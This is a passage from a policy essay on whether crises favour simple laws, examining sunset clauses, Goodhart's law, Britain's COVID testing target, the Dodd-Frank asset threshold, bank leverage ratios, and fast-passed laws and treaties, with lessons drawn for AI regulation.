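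Her case rests on a pattern she calls the iron law of financial regulation, which *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out in four steps. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when little is known about what has gone wrong. It adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem poorly. The resulting laws inevitably have flaws, since financial markets keep changing. But the American system of checks and balances makes them hard to revise or repeal.

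Romano's example of the second step is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. Advocates had been promoting its requirements for auditors and company boards for some time, and she argues that there was little evidence they would reduce audit failures. On the last step, she notes that Congress took eight years to exempt only the smallest firms from one of the act's auditing requirements. Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933, despite what she describes as substantial agreement about the problems.

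The laws in this pattern are not especially short. By Romano's count, Sarbanes-Oxley is 66 pages long and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 crisis, is 848, compared with 37 for the banking law of 1933. *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2024) adds that each crisis puts new laws on top of old ones, making the whole system more complex and opaque. Crises may thus favour proposals that are ready, as Friedman suggested, but not necessarily simple ones.

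Romano is also less charitable about delegation than Posner and Vermeule. Dodd-Frank told agencies to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies, and within a year they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano doubts that legislators made these demands to draw on the agencies' expertise. She thinks it more likely that they wanted to be seen to act, and to be able to claim the credit if the policy succeeded and blame the agency if it failed. The missed deadlines are consistent with this but don't establish a motive. As she acknowledges, Congress often sets unrealistic deadlines, and another theory is that it does so to keep agencies accountable.

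Under her proposal, as The Regulatory Review describes it, Congress would write the criteria for judging a law into the law itself, and the law would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. With a sunset clause like this, supporters need a majority to keep the law, so opponents can end it by blocking the vote instead of winning a majority to repeal it.

The main objection to sunset clauses follows from Coffee's argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. He agrees that securities reform passes only after a crash, but he worries that it is then frustrated. Ordinary investors are scattered and pay attention mainly when they have just lost money, while banks lobby all the time. As public anger fades, the industry persuades officials to weaken the rules. On this view, a sunset clause would give the industry a second chance to defeat a law when few other people are watching.

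*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that major financial laws arise from many kinds of events and coalitions, and that panic after a crash is only one cause. If so, there is less reason to single out laws passed in a crisis for expiry dates.

Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about whether legislators do better work in calm periods. Romano expects them to know more by then, while Coffee expects them to be under more one-sided pressure. Both expectations are probably right for AI. Five years is a long time in a field that changes this fast, so a number chosen in a crisis would almost certainly need revision. But the companies a law would restrict are rich and few, which makes it easier for them to organise against renewal. If a pause had a known end date, they could also buy chips and prepare larger training runs for the day it expired.

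The Patriot Act shows how sunset clauses can work in practice. Several of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and gave the others new expiry dates, which it then extended repeatedly. This suggests that an expiry date often leads to renewal. But in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics some leverage once they had new information, though it did not force a serious review by itself.

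A review clause without an expiry date would avoid Coffee's problem, but legislators could ignore the review. One compromise would keep the law in force while guaranteeing a vote on specific changes. The case for an expiry date is stronger when a law gives an official broad power, because the official would have to return to the legislature and explain how they had used it.

### The fixed line and the blank authority

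How long a law is and how much it settles vary independently:

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Settles most questions in advance | A speed limit | A tax code |
| Leaves most decisions to others | The 2001 Authorization | Much of Dodd-Frank |

A simple proposal can take two legal forms with opposite risks. A fixed limit may be set in the wrong place and stay there, whereas an open-ended grant of authority can expand far beyond what its drafters intended. For example, in the week after an AI disaster, legislators might consider two one-sentence bills. One would ban training any model with more than a certain amount of compute, and the other would authorise the president to take all necessary measures against dangerous AI.

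Under the first bill, companies would know at once what they may not do, and the president could not lawfully exempt a favoured company. But developers could find ways to make models more dangerous while staying below the limit. Under the second bill, the president could respond to these workarounds immediately, but could also do nothing, or use the power against a company whose owner supports the opposition.

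Posner and Vermeule's account suggests that the second bill would be more likely to pass. Legislators who disagree about the right number, or about whether to measure compute at all, could all vote for it. The Senate voted unanimously for the 2001 Authorization, which similarly did not name an enemy. Supporters of a compute cap may therefore be wrong to see a slow, detailed licensing bill as their main competitor.

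Lawmakers could try to combine fixed rules with flexible standards. A bill might set a limit that applies from the first day, let an agency change the limit if it publishes its reasons, and end that power after two years unless the legislature renews it. Each condition takes about a sentence to write, so Congress would have had time to add similar ones to the Authorization for Use of Military Force in September 2001.

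## The regulatory record of simple numbers used as stand-ins

A number that legislators choose in a hurry can stay in force for years, so the people it restricts have time to learn how to get around it. Public health officials and bank regulators have relied on single numbers, with mixed results.

### Why governments want numbers

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments can tax and control only what they can count, so they first simplify the societies they govern. He called a society "legible" when officials can read it in this way, and he applied the word to people and places, not to the text of a rule.

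His first example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony drew up tables to estimate how much timber a forest would yield. The tables left out almost everything else people got from the forest, such as grazing, game and medicinal plants. Foresters then replanted the land to fit the tables, with straight rows of trees of the same age and species. The first generation grew well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil, but later generations often did much worse.

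France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. The count was a good proxy for the size of a house until people began to build with fewer openings, which Scott says harmed their health for generations. The tax still raised money for more than a century, so a measure can serve its official purpose while causing harm that nobody records. Scott did not think that counting alone leads to disaster, because the worst cases also involved an authoritarian government with great faith in its own plans and people too weak to resist it.

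In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials choose numbers over their own judgment when outsiders suspect them of favouritism or incompetence. He compares the US Army Corps of Engineers with the elite engineers of the French state. The French engineers could do the calculations, but they had enough prestige to rely on their discretion. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's dams, and the Corps developed stricter cost-benefit rules to defend itself.

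This gives governments a reason to announce a number in a crisis even when they have plenty of time. A government caught unprepared by a disaster faces this kind of suspicion, and a numerical target lets it make a promise voters can check.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once officials use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and its popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

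A measure tracks a goal because of how people behave when no reward or penalty depends on the measure. Once one does, they look for the easiest way to change the number, which may do nothing for the goal. Suppose a health official has a deadline to report 1,000 more tests. Carrying them out would take 100 hours of work, while posting 1,000 kits to people's homes would take 10. If both count equally, the official will post the kits. If posted kits did not count, the easiest way to reach the target would be to carry out the tests, as intended.

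### Britain's 100,000 tests a day

On 2 April 2020, the British government promised to carry out 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day by the end of the month. National capacity was 2,100 tests a day on 8 March and 10,949 on 27 March, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), so the target required roughly a ninefold increase in five weeks.

The health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced on 1 May that the government had met its target of 100,000 tests a day, with about 122,000 on the last day of April. About 40,000 of these were kits that the programme had sent to homes or other sites, and without them the total was about 82,000. The Independent's *Coronavirus* noted that people had not yet returned the kits, and HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, revealed that the government had changed its counting method to hit the target. Even the official count fell below 100,000 within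 days.

Still, 82,000 was more than seven times the capacity of late March. The target gave officials and suppliers a common deadline and probably concentrated effort. But capacity had already grown fivefold in the 19 days before 27 March, so much of the later growth might have happened without a target.

The government next promised 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. Norgrove (2020), writing to Hancock as chair of the UK Statistics Authority, asked him to clarify the target and its context. According to Gulf Times' *Ministers misleading public on virus tests*, he wanted to know whether the 200,000 figure meant testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested. On the day Hancock announced that capacity had reached 200,000, laboratories and test sites had carried out only just over 115,000 tests, City A.M.'s *UK statistics watchdog hits out at government use of coronavirus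 testing data* reported.

In a second letter, Norgrove complained that the government appeared to want to report the highest total possible, "even at the expense of understanding". PoliticsHome's *Statistics watchdog blasts Matt Hancock over inadequate figures on coronavirus testing* quotes his view that testing statistics should help people understand the epidemic and help officials manage the programme. A national total does little for either purpose, because readers can't tell from it who is infected or where tests are short. Hancock (2020) replied that his department had set up the programme "at great speed" because the need was urgent.

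The shortage of tests was real. The inquiry later found that failing to expand testing early had left the government "effectively blind" to the spread of the virus (LBC, *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*). It also found that the test, trace and isolate system was extremely effective once established. But a test slows an epidemic only if the result arrives in time and infected people isolate, and the 100,000 target covered neither condition.

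### Germany's infection thresholds

In May 2020, German federal and state leaders agreed that a district should tighten its Covid-19 restrictions if it recorded more than 50 new infections per 100,000 residents in seven days. They justified this threshold by the capacity of local health offices to trace the contacts of infected people, although that capacity varied from place to place.

States applied the agreed limits unevenly, and in April 2021 parliament made restrictions automatic above a higher number. If a district exceeded 100 for three days in a row, a night curfew, limits on private meetings and the closure of many shops and venues took effect two days later. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The law came into force ten days after the cabinet approved the bill. That is fast for a federal statute, but familiarity may explain the speed as much as simplicity does, because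 officials, courts and the public had already known this measure of infections for a year.

These provisions expired at the end of June, as planned. Infections had fallen sharply by then, but vaccination, warmer weather and earlier restrictions all contributed, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

In September 2021, parliament made hospital admissions the main yardstick instead. Many older people were now vaccinated, so the same number of infections led to far fewer severe cases. The infection count also depended on how many people took tests. Admissions were closer to the harm the government wanted to prevent, but a slower signal. People usually enter hospital days after infection, and hospitals reported admissions late, so the first published figures were too low. A government that waited for the admissions figures would have acted after the virus had spread further.

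### The $50 billion line

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress wanted stricter supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. Banks above it had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and plan for their own orderly bankruptcy.

Although a bank can't easily hide its size, it can choose to stay under a size threshold, as New York Community Bank did for several years by keeping its assets just below the line. The threshold also treated a plain regional lender with $51 billion in assets much like a far larger bank with complicated trading operations. Congress did not link it to inflation or economic growth. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, later said the threshold was too low.

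In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It immediately exempted banks with less than $100 billion in assets and let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for those in between. The original threshold had lasted eight years. A single number is easy to weaken as well as to adopt, because an amendment only has to change the number.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, below the new threshold, and it failed the following March. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors, and concluded that weaker rules after 2018 had contributed. But the old threshold might not have saved the bank, because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, while the stress tests of the time mostly simulated recessions in which rates fall. A bank's size is a poor guide to how likely it is to fail, though it does indicate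 how much damage a failure could do.

### The case for a plain leverage ratio

A bank's capital is roughly the amount it can lose before it can no longer repay its creditors. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators relied on before 2008, counts safer assets at less than their full value.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 4 percent. If $80 billion is in mortgages with a risk weight of 50 percent and $20 billion is in business loans with a weight of 100 percent, its risk-weighted assets are $60 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 6.7 percent. If the bank replaces the business loans with government bonds that have a weight of zero, the ratio rises to 10 percent without any new capital. That is reasonable if the bonds are safe, but if the weights understate the risk of some assets,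 the bank can look stronger than it is and has a reason to buy those assets.

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England argued for simpler rules in a speech called "The Dog and the Frisbee". A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations for its flight, and they thought regulators might do better with a similar rule of thumb. They examined about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning they went into resolution (an official procedure for winding up or rescuing a bank) or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

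*Taking uncertainty seriously (2014)*, a fuller Bank of England study, covered 116 large banks in 25 countries, and 42 of the banks failed. For each measure, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated failed banks from survivors. The last column below is the share of failed banks that the cut-off caught minus the share of survivors that it wrongly flagged.

| Measure at end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, survivors | Best cut-off | Caught minus wrongly flagged |
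|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 4.15% | about 40 points |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | 8.72% | about 22 points |

The leverage ratio was clearly better but far from perfect. The Swiss bank UBS had a ratio of 1.7 percent, which correctly indicated trouble, but Wachovia, an American bank that failed because of risky mortgages, had a ratio of 5.6 percent, which looked safe.

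Simple measures also have an advantage when there are few past cases to learn from. Haldane and Madouros tried to predict American bank failures with a model that combined five indicators. When they estimated it from 100 banks, it did worse than assuming the same risk of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks it beat that assumption, but a single measure of liquidity (a bank's ready cash and similar assets) still did better. A regulator facing a new kind of danger will usually have fewer than 1,000 cases.

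### What later work changed

*Taking uncertainty seriously* points out that the banks had reported their risk-weighted ratios under the Basel I agreement, which had only a few categories of risk. The comparison was therefore not quite between simple and complex rules, and the data couldn't test the much more complicated weights that banks later calculated with their own models.

In the researchers' simulation of a typical portfolio of business loans, losses exceeded the bank's capital ten times as often as intended under the model-based rule, and never under the simpler weights. This was partly because the simpler weights required more capital, but they still did better after the researchers rescaled them to require the same average amount as the model-based rule. The model-based rule did better for the riskiest loans, because defaults were common enough for its estimates to be useful.

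Another objection comes from Haldane and Madouros's own data on about 8,500 mostly small American banks. In that sample the ranking was reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure while the leverage ratio did not. One explanation is that risk weights work better for simple banks. The other is Goodhart's law, because American regulators already limited leverage before the crisis and banks may have met the limit while buying riskier assets.

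Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern among 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America, where regulators had limited the leverage ratio, while the leverage ratio predicted it better elsewhere. They caution that other regional differences could explain this. Still, the result suggests that the leverage ratio did so well in 2006 partly because most countries had not yet made it a target. The more complicated risk-weighted ratio had been a target for years, so Goodhart's law may have affected it first.

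A number can still be useful after banks adapt to it. In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, Grill, Lang and Smith studied a large sample of European Union banks and found that a leverage requirement leads the banks it constrains to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than offsets this. But a rule that ignores risk burdens safe business most. *Leverage ratio and risk taking* gives the example of repo lending, which is short-term lending against securities.

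Most regulators now use both ratios, and Buckmann and colleagues found an advantage in combining measures. The leverage ratio alone did as well as a combination of three measures if a regulator was content to catch fewer than 80 percent of the banks that would fail. The combination raised fewer false alarms when the target was higher, and it allowed each limit to be looser. Catching 85 percent required a minimum leverage ratio of 5 percent when it was used alone, but only 4.15 percent when it was used with the other two measures. Meeting such limits does not guarantee safety, however, as Credit Suisse had met all its capital thresholds when it collapsed in March 2023, according to finews.

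### When a crude number works

A crude number is most useful when it has a close causal connection to the harm. Capital absorbs losses directly, so a bank with more of it can survive a bigger shock. A posted test kit helps prevent infections only if someone uses it and acts on the result. The connection can also weaken over time, as it did in Germany when vaccines made infections less dangerous. Training compute would likewise become a worse proxy if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less of it.

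A simple measure also has to be harder to evade than to meet. A bank can raise its leverage ratio only by finding more capital or holding fewer assets, and both are expensive. Shifting to riskier assets is cheaper, so a second measure helps. The British target was easier to evade than to meet because officials counted a kit as soon as someone posted it. They could have fixed this by counting only results, but they would have missed the deadline.

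Finally, someone has to revise the number before it goes out of date. The German restrictions of April 2021 expired after about ten weeks, which forced a decision while the situation was changing quickly. The $50 billion threshold had no expiry date, so it stayed in place until banks and their allies in Congress had enough votes to raise it substantially, which they did.

Even careful regulators can miss a needed revision. In 2019, the Bank of England decided to raise a capital buffer that banks hold in normal times and adjusted the risk-weighted minimum to compensate, but it made no matching change to the leverage rules. Leverage requirements therefore rose by accident when the higher buffer took effect. In July 2026, the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* proposed to correct this and to cut the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25 to 3 percent, with a new buffer of 0.25 percent that the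 Bank could release in a crisis. British regulators are also working on a systematic way to update their thresholds, so that they don't have to notice each outdated number separately.

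## Complex laws and treaties that passed in a crisis

A single number is quick to adopt, but legislatures in a crisis have also passed laws hundreds of pages long. The United States has done so several times since 2001, twice in less than three weeks. These laws are the best evidence against the view that only simple measures pass in an emergency.

| Law | Trigger | Days to signature | Pages as a bill | Final votes | Main origin of the text |
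|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 | 342 | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 | Justice Department proposal and earlier bills |
| Bank rescue | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 18 | 451 | House 263–171, Senate 74–25 | Three-page Treasury draft, joined to other bills |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 674 | about 2,300 | House 237–192, Senate 60–39 | Treasury plan of June 2009 |
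| CARES Act | National emergency over COVID-19, 13 March 2020 | 14 | about 880 | House voice vote, Senate 96–0 | Senate Republican draft and existing programmes |

The Authorization for Use of Military Force, a short law, was enacted one week after the 2001 attacks, while the PATRIOT Act, a long one, took more than six weeks. This fits the claim that simple measures pass sooner, although the comparison is rough because the two laws did different jobs. It is not evidence that simple measures pass more often, because both laws passed.

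### How a three-page rescue grew

On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for $700 billion. His three-page draft would have let the Treasury buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms it liked. The Treasury would have first reported to Congress after three months, and no court could have reviewed its decisions.

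Members of both parties objected, largely because the draft was so simple. They spent eight days negotiating with the administration. Republicans obtained a scheme to insure troubled assets, funded by premiums from the industry. Democrats obtained limits on executives' pay at rescued companies and more oversight. The resulting bill was 110 pages long when congressional leaders released it on a Sunday evening (PBS NewsHour, 2008). The House rejected it the next day, 228 to 205, with more than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voting against it.

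The Senate then revived the rescue by adding it to a bill on insurance cover for mental illness. The constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, and the House had already passed this one. American legislators often attach other measures to a bill that is popular or must pass, and supporters of limits on chip exports have tried this with the annual defence bill.

The new version was about four times as long, but *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2009), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, finds that the rescue itself was essentially unchanged. Most of the extra pages contained the mental health bill, energy tax credits and extensions of expired tax breaks. One clause exempted makers of children's wooden arrows from a tax. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the parts unrelated to the rescue would cost about $110 billion over ten years. A more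 relevant change raised the limit on insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000, which persuaded some members to vote for the bill.

The first version of the bailout bill would have passed if 12 members had switched sides. Four days later, the longer version won 58 new votes in the House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning*. The additions don't account for all of these votes, because share prices had fallen by about 7 percent on the day of the first vote, which probably frightened some members into changing their minds. But the Senate evidently believed that the way to pass a bill quickly was to make it longer. Each addition gave some members a reason to vote yes, and nobody needed to understand all of them.

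The extra text in the 451-page act added oversight but did little to restrict the Treasury, which received wider power than the three-page draft had asked for. Congress required reports every 30 days, created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and released the money in stages. It also widened the definition of a troubled asset to include any financial instrument that the Treasury considered necessary for market stability. The Treasury soon dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets and bought shares in banks instead, spending about $150 billion by the end of November. In December it used the programme to lend to car companies.

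Releasing the money in stages also gave Congress less control than it seemed to. Congress could pass a resolution to block the last $350 billion, but the president could veto it, so opponents would probably have needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers. When the new administration wanted the money in January 2009, a resolution to block it failed in the Senate. The *Harvard Journal on Legislation* article still describes the stages as useful, because they drew public attention to the programme at a set point and gave Congress a chance to change course as it learned more.

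### A statute assembled from earlier bills

The PATRIOT Act was mostly about surveillance, but it also covered money laundering, border security, biological weapons and payments to the families of firefighters. Congress could not have written all of this from scratch in six weeks, but some of it had already been drafted.

On 19 September 2001, the attorney general, John Ashcroft, exchanged proposals with Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his speech before the final vote, printed in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), Leahy described where many of the provisions came from. He had proposed changes to the rules for tracing phone calls and internet traffic since 1998, at first with Ashcroft, who was then a senator. The section on biological weapons drew on a bill that Senator Joe Biden had introduced in the previous Congress. Help for crime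 victims came from a bill of Leahy's already before the Senate, and a counterterrorism fund came from one he had introduced that August.

The money-laundering provisions had a similar history. A House committee had approved a money-laundering bill in 2000, and the House passed a new one in October 2001 by 412 votes to 1. House leaders wanted to keep it separate from the surveillance bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill* reported that they combined the two because of the urgency of the campaign against terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* traces parts of the final text to three bills and notes that other parts had no counterpart in any of them.

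Having a text ready was not enough to get it passed. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed wider emergency wiretap powers and a definition of domestic terrorism. The Senate set his amendment aside in a largely party-line vote, with Ashcroft in the majority. The 2001 law contains a definition very similar to Lieberman's. According to *The PATRIOT Act's Poisoned Tree*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, Biden boasted that Ashcroft had in effect sent Congress a bill he himself had been promoting since 1995. The attacks created a majority for proposals that had existed for years, much as Friedman would have expected.

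Congress also rewrote much of the administration's proposal. The House Judiciary Democratic Staff's *H.R. 3162* (2001) compares the bill with that proposal section by section. By its account, Congress left 6 of the 25 surveillance sections as proposed, changed 11, mostly to narrow them, and added 8. The staff had an interest in showing that their side had won concessions. Even so, the comparison shows that legislators can bargain over details in a crisis when the details concern laws they already know.

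Congress saved time by skipping some of its usual steps. Senate leaders did not send the bill to committee for amendment, and on 12 October, the day of the House vote, House leaders replaced their committee's bill with a version of the Senate's. Leahy complained that Ashcroft spent less than two hours at the Senate committee's only hearing with him and had still not answered members' written questions when the final bill came to a vote.

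*Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking* (William Bendix and Paul Quirk, 2013) focuses on national security letters, which let the FBI demand phone, bank and credit records without asking a judge. The PATRIOT Act made these letters easier to use. The act's expiry date applied only to provisions in its second title, so it didn't cover the letters, which were in the fifth title under "miscellaneous". Bendix and Quirk found that no member of Congress mentioned the letters in the 2001 floor debates.

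Between 2003 and 2005, the FBI issued about 140,000 of these letters and collected private records on almost 24,000 Americans and US residents. Congress left the provision unchanged when it renewed the act in 2006, although a newspaper had already reported how heavily the FBI was using it. Legislators would have found it much harder to overlook a one-page bill that let the FBI collect bank records without a judge. Long laws can pass quickly, but they may contain text that nobody has considered.

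### Existing machinery and postponed detail

The CARES Act, the main American economic response to COVID-19, went from a 247-page draft to a law in eight days. Two procedural votes failed in the Senate because Democrats wanted more money for hospitals and the unemployed and closer supervision of a $500 billion fund for companies. The final bill was more than three times as long as the draft. To supervise the fund, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight commission, as it had for the 2008 bank rescue.

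The law took effect quickly because it relied on offices that already existed. The tax authority sent most adults up to $1,200, as it had done with rebates in 2008. An agency that already guaranteed bank loans to small companies took their applications for new loans, which the government would forgive if the companies met certain conditions. The agency began taking applications a week after the president signed the law, and the first payments to households arrived about a week after that.

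Congress simplified the law where existing administrative systems were weak. Some legislators wanted unemployed people to receive their full previous wages, but many state unemployment offices had computer systems too old to calculate this for each person. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. Many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs, but the states could pay the supplement within weeks. This part of a complex law was simple more because of the offices' limited capacity than because legislators were short of time.

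AI governance has little administrative machinery of this kind. A tax authority already has most taxpayers' addresses, but few governments have inspectors who know what large AI data centres are computing. A legislature could pass a long AI law as quickly as Congress passed the CARES Act, but it could be years before anyone applied it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took nearly two years to pass, and the bank panic had been over for more than a year when President Obama signed it. It is therefore weak evidence about hurried decisions, but it does show that a legislature can pass a very complicated reform after the urgency has faded, if a party with a large majority still wants it.

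Its supporters also had to make concessions to win votes. Negotiators dropped a $19 billion levy on banks after a Republican senator whose vote they needed objected, and they exempted car dealers from the new consumer finance agency. These concessions made the law longer and its coverage less consistent. They also left hundreds of decisions to regulators, as Romano's count of the required rules shows.

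One of those rules was the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from making most kinds of trade for their own profit. Five agencies finished writing it in December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply, almost seven years after Lehman Brothers failed. The first CARES Act loans were made three weeks after the declaration of a national emergency. Dodd-Frank and the CARES Act were both very long, so length does not explain the difference. The CARES Act mostly told existing offices to hand out money, while the Volcker Rule required regulators to decide which of a bank's trades served its customers and which served only the bank.

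### Two treaties in five months and a third in eight years

Treaties usually take longer than statutes, but governments negotiated two within months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, IAEA member states adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. Of the cases in this section, these three treaties come closest to a paired comparison, because they share a trigger, a subject and a host institution.

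| | Early notification | Assistance | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 1986 | September 1986 | June 1994 |
| In force | October 1986 | February 1987 | October 1996 |
| Articles | 17 | 19 | 35 |
| Main duty | Tell other countries about an accident whose radiation could affect them | Decide promptly whether to help a country that asks | License and inspect nuclear plants, keep a separate regulator, and report to other governments |

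The treaty with twice as many articles took more than eight years, while the other took five months. This seems to support the claim that simple proposals pass sooner, but several other differences between the treaties could account for the delay.

The treaties differ in how much they require of governments. Under the notification convention, a government has little to do until it has an accident. It must then report what happened, when and where, and pass on information such as the weather and the measured radiation. The assistance convention lets a government refuse a request for help. The safety convention, by contrast, covers how a country runs its own nuclear industry every day. A one-sentence treaty proposed in 1986 to close all Chernobyl-type reactors would have been simpler than any of these, but the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused to sign it.

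Preparation sped up these agreements too. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information about accidents in 1985. Government experts drew on these when they met in Vienna in the summer of 1986, and they finished both drafts in about four weeks. But existing text could not produce an agreement that some governments did not want. The IAEA had also been publishing safety standards for nuclear plants since the 1970s, and some governments already wanted to make such standards binding in 1986, but others saw the safety of their plants as their own business.

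The politics also changed between the treaties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried more about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in eastern Europe, and the governments that owned them wanted Western help. The safety convention was partly a response to these later events. Negotiators still made it mild, with no detailed technical standards and no penalties. It relies on meetings at which governments question each other's reports.

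As Chatham House says, Chernobyl catalysed agreement on international nuclear safety norms, but this took about a decade. In the first months, governments agreed only on how to behave after an accident. For AI, this suggests that a crisis might quickly produce a treaty on reporting serious incidents to other countries, especially if one had already been drafted. A treaty on how each country supervises its own AI developers would probably take much longer, even if it were short.

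Chatham House also concludes from its studies of the financial crisis, a global cyberattack and COVID-19 that crisis-driven governance works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The nuclear treaties fit this conclusion, because the IAEA could host the talks and pass on notifications from the first day. No international body has a comparable role in AI, so negotiators of even a modest incident treaty would have to decide who receives the reports.

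### Short names for long laws

A simple public description lets politicians defend a complex law without explaining it. Few voters could describe what the PATRIOT Act did to the rules on tracing phone calls, but they could understand its name. The full title, "Uniting and Strengthening America by Providing Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism", was plainly chosen to spell "USA PATRIOT", and members of Congress who voted against it risked appearing unpatriotic. The CARES Act was named in the same way, and to most people it meant the $1,200 payment.

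It is hard to know how many votes a name wins, since the politicians also had stronger reasons to act. A name can also hurt a proposal. The bank rescue became known as the Wall Street bailout, and Senator Sherrod Brown described his constituents' reaction to the first proposal as "universally negative". The treaty on early notification needed no slogan, because its title made its purpose clear.

Labels also affect which parts of a long law people examine. After the PATRIOT Act passed, librarians campaigned against a section that let the FBI obtain business records with a court order, because they feared agents would use it to see what people read. It became known as the "library provision". In 2006, Congress raised the standard of evidence for all such orders and added special protection for libraries and bookshops. Bendix and Quirk report that an audit later found only 36 of these orders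 in five years. None were for library records, and they took an average of 147 days to obtain. The FBI was also issuing tens of thousands of national security letters a year, but these had no popular nickname and attracted little attention until the press revealed the numbers.

If an AI law combined a ban on the most dangerous training runs with a dozen reporting duties, the public argument might similarly be about the ban alone. That could help the duties pass, but a badly drafted one could also go unnoticed.

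### Bills that failed, and what page counts miss

All these laws and treaties passed, but other bills failed during the pandemic. In May 2020, the House passed the HEROES Act, a $3 trillion relief bill of more than 1,800 pages, by 208 votes to 199, but the Senate never passed it. In December, the House voted 275 to 134 for a very short bill to raise new relief payments from $600 to $2,000, and the Senate did not pass that either. Both bills failed largely because the Senate's Republican leaders opposed them. Two bills are far too few to estimate how often long and short bills fail in a crisis.

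Page counts are also a poor measure of complexity. The CARES Act has about 880 pages when printed as a bill, with wide margins and large type, but only 335 in the official collection of laws. Dodd-Frank has about 2,300 pages as a bill and 848 by Romano's count. Comparing laws across the two formats can therefore exaggerate the length of one by a factor of two or three. Length is also a poor guide to how hard a law is to carry out. For example, Congress can extend an expired tax break by changing a date, and the tax authority goes on as before.

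A more useful question is whether the parts of a law depend on one another. The three American laws that passed within weeks were largely bundles of separable measures. Congress could have removed the tax exemption for wooden arrows without affecting the bank rescue, or the payments to firefighters' families without affecting the wiretaps. Legislators can assemble a bundle quickly because different people write the pieces and each piece has its own supporters. Dodd-Frank and the nuclear safety convention contain many more duties that work only in combination, such as licensing, which means little without inspections. Dodd-Frank took almost two years, and the convention took more than eight.

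This weakens the case against the assumption that crises favour simple proposals. Long laws can pass in an emergency, but none of those that passed quickly was mainly a set of linked duties with new institutions to run it. An AI law that combined an incident-reporting duty, protection for whistleblowers and money for a testing institute could pass as a bundle, since each part is useful alone. A licensing scheme is harder to bundle because its parts depend on each other. If legislators removed the inspectors to win a few votes, the licences would still exist, but nobody could check whether companies were meeting their terms.

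## Statistical studies of which policies get adopted

Political scientists who study policy diffusion, the spread of laws and programmes from one government to another, examine far more cases than a handful of emergency laws. They typically take a policy that one American state introduced and record when, if ever, each of the other states adopted it. Their evidence therefore includes governments that did nothing, which studies of famous crises mostly leave out.

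Many of these researchers use event history analysis. For each year, they estimate how the chance that a state without a policy will adopt it depends on factors such as the party in power, what neighbouring states have done, and the policy itself.

### Complexity among other attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers listed five attributes that affect how readily people take up something new, and Federalism in America's *Policy Diffusion* applies his list to policies:

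- relative advantage, or how much better the policy seems than what it would replace
- compatibility with existing values and practices
- complexity, or how hard the policy is to understand and use
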